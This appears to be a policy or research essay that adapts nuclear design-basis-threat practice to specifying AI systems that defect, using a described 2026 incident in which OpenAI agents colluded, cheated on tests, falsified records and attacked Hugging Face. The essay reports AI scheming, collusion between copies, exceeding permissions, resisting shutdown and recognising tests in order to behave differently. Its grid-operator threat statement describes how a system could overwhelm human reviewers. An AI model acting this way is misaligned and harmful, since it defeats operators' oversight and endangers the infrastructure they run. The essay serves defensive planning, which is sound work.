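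The free starting access is the less serious of these simplifications for a defecting system, because an AI system working inside a company already has such access. The missing alarms matter more, because an insider usually depends on going unnoticed and these tests don't measure stealth. The IAEA's rule about ignoring existing security doesn't remove this problem, because officials who can't count on one site's fence still need to know whether the adversary can get through fences. The tests also leave out sabotage of assigned work.

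In other respects the results understate what the models can do. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and performance was still rising at that limit. On a separate set of narrower tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, so that set can no longer measure the limit of its ability. A drafter should treat the spring 2026 counts as a minimum for later models.

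### Conduct evidence: the Hugging Face incident

AISI's tests show what models can do when someone tells them to attack. The most detailed evidence of what they do without such an instruction comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

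OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. On 11 July most of those then in contact turned their attention to Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators, probably because an outside process stopped them. Hugging Face locked the others out on 13 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

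The agents divided the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. The agents also duplicated effort and ignored one another's requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues still judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached.

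These numbers are evidence about correlated defection. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. But OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 in contact with the group made up at most 6 percent of the total. A drafter who has to assume a number of defecting copies therefore needs to know whether the copies can communicate with each other. The incident doesn't show whether copies with no channel between them would defect together, which is the case that worried the drafter of a beta-factor estimate.

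To learn the agents' motives, the investigators could read the reasoning that each agent wrote out as it worked, evidence that police almost never have. They had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Of these agents, 97 mentioned information about the program that would score the test, or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents.

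Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. It attributes the incident to agents that cheated on the test, rarely gave up, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

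In the IAEA's terms, the agents' motivation was to get a test score, and their intention was to break into another company's systems. An official who screened potential adversaries by motivation alone would have excluded them, because wanting to pass a test hardly seems like a reason to attack anyone.

Other developers' agents have acted in similar ways, though less detail is public. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and cite an AISI incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. This makes it less likely that the behaviour comes from something peculiar to OpenAI's training.

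### How far to trust the account

The IAEA's test of credibility covers a source's honesty and expertise, and the incident shows that access matters as much. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", drawing on a technical report by Hugging Face, which was studying the intrusion from outside. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task and that this very rarely held them back. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The finding rests on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, but it is better evidence than the earlier account because the investigators could see what the agents wrote before they acted.

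The investigators were not fully independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, chose the dates, agreed on the questions, and could remove non-public information. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

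The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. These analysts made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not see them lie but could not rule it out. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because about 7 percent contain entries that the agents had falsified, though as far as anyone could tell only in small trials.

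Despite these weaknesses, the figures for scale are fairly solid. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The breakdown of motives is less reliable because they had no time to check the sorting in detail.

OpenAI also had early evidence that it failed to use. One of its teams noticed the message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know what the earlier observations meant, and they cleared the message board without realising its importance. The tests then resumed. The IAEA recommends that every organisation involved in a threat assessment set up a way to share threat information before it needs one, and this advice also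 applies to teams within a company.

### A test score and a bid for control

None of this evidence shows a plan to seize control. The agents were taking a test that assigned them to attack software, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. Their stated aims mostly concerned the score. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that tampered with records wanted to deceive the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to deceive people.

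However, the outside evidence about motive is incomplete. OpenAI excluded the period between 13 and 19 July from the investigation, although agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters during that time. The investigators also did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR considers both questions part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months. An experiment might answer the second question, but the investigators could not run one on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That step was sensible for security, but it deprived the investigators of the best available source of evidence about intention.

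Commentators on the incident disagree more about what it predicts than about what happened. A post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls it a major warning shot, and OpenAI uses a similar phrase. If the agents were only pursuing a score, developers could prevent much of the behaviour by removing unsolvable tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to give up. If training has given them a general habit of acquiring access, the habit will appear in other work too. OpenAI gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued credentials and other access that might be useful to the group.

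### When a model recognises a test

Developers can look for such a habit by testing, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI describes the agents as "metagaming", meaning that they reasoned explicitly about how a test or training process works in order to score higher. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to run a check that OpenAI's version did not include. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct answer, which gained them nothing. Agents that tried to alter the record of their actions did not try to alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Their conduct seems to have depended on what they thought someone would check.

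A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves well in all of those, but defects at rate d in every other situation, including real use. Testers will then observe a rate of

(1 − r) × d

If a company runs 3,000 tests and sees no defection, it can be 95 percent confident that the model defects in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tests. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its defection rate in real use could be as high as 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the result puts no limit on how often it defects in real use. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often models recognise tests, and the rate may rise as models improve.

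The Hugging Face agents don't fit this picture neatly, because they knew they were taking a test and misbehaved anyway. Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use, especially when they reward attacks and set tasks that nobody can complete. So a model's behavior in tests could lead a drafter to either underestimate or overestimate the threat.

Evidence of capability is less prone to this problem. A model could hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it can't complete a 32-step attack that is beyond its ability. A drafter can therefore rely on successes but should be cautious about failures and clean records. This supports the IAEA's procedure, in which officials judge capability first and don't rule out a capable adversary because of doubtful evidence about its intentions.

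### The missing record of attacks

Insurers can estimate how often burglaries happen because there are many burglaries and a known number of houses. No comparable record exists for AI systems that turn against their operators. The Hugging Face incident could count as one event or 700, though one is closer to the truth because the agents shared a message board and most were copies of the same model. The number of runs in which nothing went wrong is just as uncertain, and OpenAI withheld some figures about its own runs as commercially sensitive. Counts also depend on how hard people look. OpenAI did not measure how often agents had communicated without permission during earlier training until after the incident, when it used monitoring that it had improved with hindsight.

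Nuclear regulators specify an attack that has never happened, which is a good reason to think it is not too early to specify a defecting AI system. *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011), a training presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, summarises the trained, armed force that 10 CFR 73.1 requires US plants to defeat. No such force has ever attacked an American reactor, and the NRC calls its sabotage threat a "reasonable hypothetical threat".

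A design basis threat (DBT) assumes an attack and leaves out its probability, so drafters don't need to know how often such attacks occur. This does less to justify the choice of any particular AI adversary. Nuclear officials build their composite adversary largely from things people have done, such as setting off truck bombs or attacking with automatic rifles. Drafters can now do the same for part of an AI threat statement. Agents have gone beyond the systems they had permission to attack, recruited hundreds of copies and falsified records, and models have taken over undefended networks in simulation. The sources for these incidents contain no case of a system that behaves well for months while it waits for an opening, or that quietly corrupts its assigned work to serve a long-term aim.

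A drafter may still include such behaviour, since the IAEA accepts credible capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, and patient human insiders provide an analogue. But the threat statement should mark each item as observed in an incident, demonstrated in a test or assumed by analogy. The IAEA recommends that an assessment record how credible its information is, and reviewers will need these labels to decide which items to reconsider when new evidence arrives.

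## Writing down the adversary's attributes

Once the evidence is sorted, the drafter can start filling in values. The IAEA's guide to threat assessment ends with a model DBT, a blank form for a regulator to complete. It has one column for an armed adversary, one for an unarmed adversary, and about twenty rows. Some rows apply to any attack, such as funding, inside help and planning skills. Others cover physical attack (weapons, explosives, willingness to die) or computer attack (software tools, expertise, the ability to tamper with suppliers). For most entries the regulator chooses from a short list, such as stealth or force, but the size of the attacking group has to be filled in as a number.

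The drafter of an AI threat statement can cross out most of the physical rows. The two columns also need replacing, because every AI system is unarmed. More useful columns would separate copies that can change a critical system from copies that can only read or advise. Both kinds may take part in the same defection, but they can do very different amounts of damage.

### An adversary written for reuse

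Computer scientists have tried to describe a general adversary before. In the early 2000s, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues were redesigning LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system in which libraries each keep copies of academic journals and their computers cooperate to detect and repair damage. The first version had proved vulnerable to various attacks. The team looked for an existing description of an internet attacker and found none, so in 2004 they published the one they had assumed, in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, as a step towards a description that other designers could reuse.

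They separated capabilities from intentions, as military planners do. Their adversary can use unlimited computing power, assume unlimited identities, conspire, eavesdrop and forge messages, exploit flaws that many machines share, and uncover secrets. It may intend to damage the system unnoticed, discredit it with constant false alarms, stop it working, steal from it, or spy on its users.

Rosenthal and colleagues based their adversary's numbers on the Code Red worm, which infected more than 350,000 computers. To add a margin, they assumed a worm three times as large, with a tenth of the machines still infected after three months. Their adversary can therefore use 1,000,000 machines for 100 hours, or 100,000 machines for 100 days, and can pose as a million internet addresses. Another designer could use these figures without studying worms.

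The designer must ignore practical obstacles to several of the adversary's capabilities. Attackers compete for the same infected machines, for example, but the designer must assume that all of those machines may attack this one system. Spreading information quickly among so many machines is also hard, but the designer must assume a "single distributed adversary with instantaneous self-awareness".

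Someone drafting a threat for an AI system can measure the adversary in copies and hours, as the paper does in machines and hours, and can likewise start from an observed event. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that a system was unlikely to survive their adversary unimpaired, and that nobody could afford to test one on that scale. They advised designers to slow the failure down so that people have time to step in. A drafter who assumes the worst case in every row will probably also describe an adversary that the system is unlikely to withstand and that nobody can afford to test against. It makes more sense to assume the worst case only where the evidence is poor and the value strongly affects what the defender has to build.

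### The attributes and their AI counterparts

The table takes the attributes of a nuclear DBT in turn. The last three rows have no real precedent in nuclear security.

| Attribute | Nuclear DBT | AI threat statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | People in the attacking force | Copies running at once, and how many could act together | Changes meaning |
| Skill | Military training, engineering, computer skills | Types of task, with a length and success rate for each | Changes meaning |
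| Knowledge of the site | Enough to pick out the equipment that matters | Every document, log and message the copies can read | Carries over |
| Equipment | Weapons, explosives, tools, vehicles | Software tools, credentials, money, computing power | Changes meaning |
| Inside help | An employee who gives information or disables alarms | Access the operator has already granted, plus any staff who help | Changes meaning |
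| Tactics | Stealth, deception, diversion, force | Stealth, deception, diversion | Carries over, except force |
| Coordination | Several groups attacking to a plan | Shared files and messages, or identical behaviour without contact | Changes meaning |
| Willingness to be lost | "Willing to kill or be killed" | A copy carries on although its operators will shut it down | Changes meaning |
| Copying itself | None | Further copies the system could start | No precedent |
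| Speed | Human speed | Actions per minute | No precedent |
| Reading the specification | Secrecy keeps it from attackers | The adversary may work where the document is stored | No precedent |

Of the adversary's attributes, tactics carry over best to AI systems. According to the IAEA's 2020 guide to insider threats, insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and can spread an act over a long period. For example, an insider might falsify records to repeatedly remove small amounts of material. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven signs that an AI system may be slipping out of its operators' control. Several describe the same conduct, including deceiving people, pursuing a goal covertly while appearing to comply, and manipulating vulnerable users.

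The drafter can also borrow the "each of the following modes" wording from the Code of Federal Regulations. For AI, the modes could be one copy acting alone, several copies working through one system, copies spread across different systems, and any of these working with an outside attacker.

Skill needs more than one value. A human attacker's training gives a rough idea of everything he can do, but a model may be excellent at software and poor at reading a blurred diagram. The entry should list types of task and give a time horizon for each, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A tester can check an entry such as "software tasks of eight hours, half the time." Reliability matters because errors compound. If a plan needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the whole plan works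 in about 35 percent of attempts. That rate is enough if the model has many copies and no penalty for failure, but it may not be if one failure alerts the staff.

Knowledge of the site means about the same for an AI system as for a human insider, but the AI often has more of it, because a copy can search the whole archive while an employee remembers only part of what he has read. A copy may remember nothing from its last session, but notes in a shared folder would make up for that.

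Equipment is mostly what the operator provides, such as credentials, software tools and a computing budget. The drafter must also allow for what a system could obtain for itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include unauthorised acquisition of resources in their list of seven signs, and they count gaining higher permissions and recruiting people to help as examples.

Copying differs from equipment because it can change the size of the force during the attack, whereas a nuclear planner assumes a fixed number of attackers. An AI system that can start new copies is limited only by the computing power it can reach, so the statement needs an entry for that limit. The system's speed matters in a similar way, since the people who respond to an attack work no faster than before.

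### The AI system as the insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that US government agencies should treat a deployed AI system as an insider because it has inside access. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their operators. The paper reduces the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, whether deliberate or mistaken.

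There is strong evidence that AI models have this kind of access. They now run on the US military's classified networks, and GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI service, has more than 1.3 million users. Evidence of the harmful actions comes mainly from research settings, where models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues concede that behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use.

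Most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover AI models. A threat statement can avoid this gap by defining an insider as any person or AI system with authorised access.

They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. This is reasonable as a claim about access and harm, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the specification, because insider programmes rely on assumptions about people. The IAEA guide divides active insiders into violent and non-violent ones, and expects non-violent insiders, like passive ones, to stop if they are likely to be identified. A non-violent insider might risk the act being noticed, but probably not being identified as the person who did it. This expectation depends on the consequences a person would face after being identified.

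A copy of a model faces no such consequences, and some of the Hugging Face agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. But a model might still try to avoid being caught, because if the operator identifies one defecting copy, the developer may withdraw or retrain them all. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report experiments in which models acted to avoid shutdown or preserve their goals. So a system could treat single copies as expendable and still be careful about exposing the model as a whole. The safe entry under "willingness to be lost" is that the threat of shutdown deters no copy, since the defender benefits if it does deter some.

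The IAEA guide is more helpful on what gives an insider an advantage. It lists access, authority and knowledge, and notes that an insider may need only some of them. A manager at headquarters who rarely enters a plant could still issue a forged order to deliver material elsewhere. AI systems can also have authority without access. One copy of a model might only approve or reject the work of other copies and never touch the equipment, but its review may be the only safeguard against a dangerous command.

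*AI Security Priorities* describes internally deployed AI systems as "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. They have an insider's access and enough labour to overwhelm security methods that rely on manual checks.

### Permissions in place of skill

Skill is the attribute drafters are most likely to get wrong. Tests can understate it, and a developer may replace the model with a stronger one before the statement is a year old. Permissions are easier to establish because the operator grants and records them.

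*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) shows how to work out which permissions matter. It distinguishes affordances, which are the resources around a system that it could use to affect the world, from permissions, which are what the system is authorised to do with those resources. In the paper's invented example, an intelligence agency's AI assistant holds 11 pages of notes from a top secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking, and an analyst cleared only to the secret level asks for a summary. Of the four possible responses, one overclassifies the unmarked lines and two could leak top secret material.

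The three researchers list ten permissions that the system would plausibly need to carry out the three wrong responses. Withdrawing two of them, permission to add markings to the notes and permission to summarise unmarked lines, blocks all three responses. The system can still respond correctly by proposing markings for a person to confirm and leaving those lines out of the summary. The method applies the old security principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the permissions needed for the job.

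A method that works backwards from a model's mistakes on a test can miss actions that an adversary could choose but no test question covered. A system's permissions limit what it can do whether it errs or defects. An entry in the list of permissions, such as "30 copies can issue switching commands", stays true when the developer ships a more capable model, and an auditor can check it against the access records.

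A statement based only on permissions has three gaps. Permission to write and run code has no clear boundary, because the code can do whatever the machine running it is allowed to do. A copy that can email staff can ask them to do things it isn't allowed to do itself. And a capable model might obtain permissions that nobody gave it. Researchers have seen models covertly try to use restricted tools in experiments, and OpenAI's agents communicated without permission.

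The statement therefore still includes skill, but only to determine how far beyond its granted permissions the drafter must assume the system can go. The list of granted permissions may be enough for a weak model, but for a strong one the drafter should add whatever the system could reach with a colleague's credentials or through a known flaw.

The operator also chooses some of the adversary's attributes by setting its permissions. A nuclear plant can't reduce the number of rifles its assumed attackers carry, but an organisation can weaken its AI adversary by withdrawing access. This reduces risk if the withdrawal works. Being able to set permissions also tempts the organisation to record the access it meant to grant, so the entries should come from tests of what each copy can reach.

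### How many act together

As an invented example, suppose a grid operator runs 300 copies of one model in its control centre. Thirty of the copies can issue switching commands, which open and close the circuit breakers that connect parts of the network. Twelve people are on shift. The operator's engineers have found that a wide blackout would take at least five insiders with switching rights acting together, because the remaining safeguards could contain a smaller group. Each insider has a probability of 0.01 of defecting in a given year.

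If there are exactly five such insiders and they decide independently, the probability that all five defect is

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

or 1 in 10 billion. If they are copies that always behave alike, one defects only when all do, and the probability is 0.01, or 1 in 100. The individual probability is the same in both cases, yet the blackout is 100 million times more likely in the second.

Real copies probably lie somewhere between. The beta-factor model of common-cause failure, extended from two safeguards to five insiders, gives

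P(all five defect) ≈ ((1 − β)p)⁵ + βp

where β is the share of defections with a cause common to all. The operator also has 30 copies with switching rights, any five of which would do, so the table includes that case.

| Share of defections with a common cause (β) | Five insiders, all needed | Any five of 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 86,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
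| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If one defection in a hundred has a common cause, the probability that five insiders defect together rises a millionfold. At that level of correlation and above, almost all the risk comes from the second term of the formula, which doesn't depend on how many insiders the attack needs. If the operator changed its procedures so that a blackout took ten insiders, full correlation would still give a probability of 1 in 100. The correlation entry therefore affects whether it is worth requiring several insiders more than any other entry in the statement.

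Correlation also affects how much warning the operator gets. If each of 300 copies has a 0.01 probability of defecting in a given year, the operator should expect three defections a year on average, whether the copies are independent or correlated. If they are independent, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one defection in any given year, so the staff would probably learn that something was wrong. If they are fully correlated, an average of 99 years in 100 pass without a defection, and in the other year all 300 copies defect.

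In the 1990s, the American DBT consisted of three attackers in one team and one passive insider, according to NEI Magazine. Planners kept the number small because the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect a conspiracy of more than a few people. That was already doubtful for insiders. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, thefts outside the nuclear industry regularly involve several insiders conspiring. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required the NRC to consider help from several employees, as well as large, coordinated teams. The reasoning fails altogether for copies of one AI model, because they may not need any contact with each other to conspire.

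At the grid operator, five of the 30 copies would be enough to cause the blackout. Nearly all 30 would take part if they joined at the same rate as the Hugging Face agents that had been in long contact with one another. At the rate for all the agents OpenAI had launched, which was at most 6 percent, only about two would join, too few for the blackout. The operator could justify a lower number only by showing that its copies can't communicate and that the same circumstances wouldn't lead them all to defect, and the second condition is very hard to show.

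Google DeepMind's threat model, the *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), takes the cautious approach of treating the company's internally deployed models as one coordinated attacker.

An operator could also reduce the number by using different models. Rosenthal and colleagues faced a similar problem with flaws in shared software. Systems of cooperating computers can't survive for long once more than about a third of them are faulty or hostile, so they called for at least four independent versions of the software, assigned at random. One flaw would then affect about a quarter of the machines. Four AI models would give the same protection only if they were independent, which is doubtful when developers train them on much of the same public text.

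### A threat statement for the grid operator

In the invented example, 20 copies approve or reject the commands of the 30, another 90 maintain software, and the other 160 write forecasts and reports. After each clause, a label gives its basis: the operator's access records, an observed incident, a test, or an assumption by analogy with human insiders or other cases.

The operator must protect the control centre against an adversary with the following attributes.

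1. The adversary is the model in every copy the operator runs. All 300 copies may defect together. (Assumption, partly based on an observed incident)
2. Thirty copies can issue switching commands, 20 can approve or reject those commands, and 90 can change software. The other 160 can read records and send messages to staff. (Access records)
3. The adversary can operate in each of these modes: one copy alone, several copies through one system, several copies through different systems, and any of these together with an outside attacker. (Assumption)
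4. The 50 copies that issue or approve commands can act within the same minute, at any hour of the year. (Assumption)
5. Each of the 30 switching copies can issue six commands a minute, which makes 180 a minute in all. (Test)
6. The adversary can start up to 100 further copies on the operator's computers. These have no switching rights. (Test)
7. Every copy can read the network diagrams, the operating procedures, the fault log and the staff rota, and can share what it reads with every other copy. (Access records)
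8. Every copy can complete software and analysis tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, in at least half of its attempts. This includes copies that normally do simpler work. (Test)
9. The adversary holds the credentials the operator has issued to it, and can obtain those of one ordinary member of staff. It has no money of its own. (Access records; the staff credentials are an assumption)
10. One employee may help the adversary, knowingly or not, by giving information or by taking an action it requests. (Assumption)
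11. The adversary may work normally for up to a year before it acts. It may give staff false reports and raise false alarms to divert them. (Falsified records observed; the rest is assumption)
12. Shutting down one copy, or threatening to, does not deter the others. (Assumption, partly based on an observed incident)
13. The adversary can't enter a substation or use physical force, except through people who help it. (Assumption)
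14. The adversary knows in general how organisations write statements like this one, but has not read this document. (Assumption)

The threat statement leaves out the 12 people on shift because it describes the attacker and they are part of the defence. The adversary can still learn their number from the rota in clause 7. The statement also leaves out the five insiders needed for a blackout, because that number describes the network. If each of the 12 people on shift could judge one command a minute and did nothing else, they could check 12 of the 180 commands per minute in clause 5.

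Clause 2 will probably cause the most argument inside the company. Managers may well have counted the 20 approving copies as a safeguard, but the statement puts those copies on the attacker's side. The operator could still use them to catch ordinary mistakes.

Clause 14 is the hardest to keep true. The IAEA wants every DBT protected as sensitive information. For the grid operator, that means storing the statement where none of the 90 software copies can read it and never asking the model to help edit it. Clause 11 needs this protection more than clause 1, because a system that had read clause 11 would know to wait thirteen months. Clause 1 already includes every copy the operator runs, so reading it would not reveal a number that the adversary could exceed.

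## Deciding where the specification stops

The grid operator's threat statement assumes that the adversary can start up to 100 further copies of itself on the operator's own computers. The operator has no duty to prepare for more than 100, or for copies running on someone else's machines. Every threat specification has limits, and they determine what the operator is responsible for. The operator must defeat an adversary within those limits at its own expense. Responsibility for anything beyond them falls to the state or to nobody, because leaving an attack out of a specification doesn't oblige anyone else to stop it.

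In the United States, two rules limit the nuclear DBT. A 1967 rule concerns who the attacker is, and a rule the NRC stated in 2003 concerns what a private guard force can do.

### Enemies of the United States

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. The reactors would run until about 2011, and he argued that the risk over that whole period mattered more than the risk in 1967.

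The hearing board admitted him but asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, whether enemy attack was relevant. The AEC answered six days later that it had already proposed a rule excluding the subject, and the board then stopped Siegel's questions. The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, took effect that October and exempts companies from having to protect their plants against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". It was still in force in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

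The AEC gave three reasons for leaving enemies out. Nobody could predict an enemy's attack accurately or design a civilian plant to withstand it. The country had always relied on its armed forces for such protection, and all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the AEC did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings.

Siegel sued and lost. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, McGowan (1968) wrote for a federal appeals court that Congress had not told the AEC to consider enemy action. He accepted the agency's view that requiring every company to prove its plant safe from foreign weapons for the plant's whole life would "stifle utterly" civilian nuclear power. But Congress did expect an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

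The threat from an AI system that a company has installed and given credentials is much more like treachery or negligence within the company than an attack by a Cuban bomber. The AEC's point about shared burdens supports the same conclusion. A foreign enemy attacks a reactor because of a quarrel with the whole country, so it is fair for the whole country to pay for the defence. A company that chooses to run an AI system and keeps the profit has a weaker claim on the public's help.

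The 1967 enemy rule depends on the attacker's identity, while the DBT, which the NRC added later, depends on capability. This difference has led to two disputes. According to Hall (2009) in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, a later ruling on the DBT, the industry argued in 1994 that the enemy rule excused it from defending against truck bombs. The NRC disagreed, because a company can build a vehicle barrier but cannot practically defend itself against missiles. In 2007, some commenters asked why al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the United States, and industry commenters said that any stronger DBT would conflict with the enemy rule. The NRC replied that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are different concepts. A plant must be ready for any attacker whose capabilities fall within the DBT.

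A boundary based on the adversary's identity would be unworkable for AI. Suppose a model sabotages its work because a foreign intelligence service planted a trigger in its training data. To the operator, this might look exactly like a model that developed the behavior without outside interference. If the operator's duty depended on the cause, the operator would find out whether it had been responsible for preventing the sabotage only after the damage was done, if at all. A threat statement for AI should therefore set its boundary by what the system can do and what it can access.

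### What private guards can be expected to defeat

The NRC strengthened the DBT by order on 29 April 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC's announcement described the new version as the largest reasonable threat that a regulated private guard force should be expected to defend against under existing law. The NRC kept this test in its 2007 rule and applied it to the whole DBT.

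The NRC's main example of an unreasonable demand was requiring plants to defend against an attacker whom only military weapons could stop, because their guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians can buy. Congress had just allowed the agency to authorise more powerful weapons for guards, and the NRC noted that it could strengthen the DBT if guards became more capable. The boundary can therefore move when the defender's equipment changes, even if the attackers stay the same.

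This test is based on what the defender can defeat, while a threat assessment is based on what attackers could credibly do, so the two can give different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that intelligence officers consider an attack by twelve people credible, but a private force can reasonably be expected to defeat only eight. A DBT based on the guards' ability would specify eight attackers and would not mention the other four. If the drafter records both numbers, the government can see how much of the threat it has to handle itself.

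Several commenters wanted the NRC to state where the company's duty ends and the government's begins. The NRC thought a fixed line was neither possible nor desirable, and preferred that companies, police and federal agencies plan together. It expected guards who met a stronger force to keep fighting, though with "a graded reduction in effectiveness".

That makes sense during an attack, because nobody wants guards to stop at a legal boundary. But it leaves the government's share of the work unspecified. Two commenters said that outside help could not arrive in time in some large cities. The NRC treated the capabilities of outside responders as beyond the scope of the rule, although it described joint reviews with the Department of Homeland Security to improve them. A company has to show the NRC that it can defeat the DBT, but the rule requires no similar proof from the police or the army.

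Some commenters concluded that the federal government should take over plant security, at least if private guards could not be expected to stop an air attack. The NRC replied that it had no authority to do this or to order troops to a plant. It also thought the change would be unwise, because separate chains of command for safety and security could cause confusion in an emergency. It estimated that a federal force would need more than 7,000 new employees, over twice the agency's staff, and could cost more than $1 billion a year.

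### The twelve factors

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to begin revising the DBT within 90 days, finish within 18 months after that, and consider at least twelve factors. The table shows how the NRC handled each factor in the 2007 rule.

| Factor in the Act | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| 1. The events of 11 September 2001 | Added several modes of attack and attackers willing to die |
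| 2. Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents |
| 3. Large, coordinated teams | Added multiple groups; kept the number secret |
| 4. Help from several employees | Stopped limiting inside help to one person |
| 5. Suicide attacks | Added "willing to kill or be killed" |
| 6. Threats by water and air | Added water; left out air |
| 7. Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed the upper limit on weapons; kept bomb sizes secret |
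| 8. Sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Assumed enough knowledge to choose targets |
| 9. Long-lasting fires | Left them out, as results of an attack; dealt with them by separate orders |
| 10. Attacks on spent fuel shipments | Issued a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| 11. Emergency planning | Kept it outside the DBT |
| 12. Theft or diversion of material | Kept the separate theft threat and made clear that it covers diversion |

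The law required the NRC to "consider" these factors. The agency took this to mean that it could consider a factor and still leave it out of the rule, and the court later agreed. Hall pointed out that the first factor is a set of historical events, so Congress could hardly have meant the list to be copied into the rule as threats.

The first and third factors led to an argument about the number of attackers. Nineteen hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks, and several commenters wanted the DBT to include at least that many. The NRC noted that one official terrorism report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. Its staff had also analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare very large ones. That evidence could support a number below nineteen, but the NRC also described the DBT's attacking force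 as the largest that private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat. The public still can't tell whether the number came from the evidence about attackers or from the limits of the guards.

### The dispute over aircraft

In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a nuclear policy non-profit, petitioned the NRC to add air attack to the DBT. It wanted companies to build "beamhenges", shields of steel beams, cables and netting that would stand some distance from the important buildings and break up an airliner before it hit them. Attorneys general from seven states supported the petition. The petition received 845 comments, of which 528 were form letters.

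When the NRC proposed its new DBT in November 2005, it left out air attack and deferred the question to the final rule. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposal asked for beamhenges or similar barriers against aircraft.

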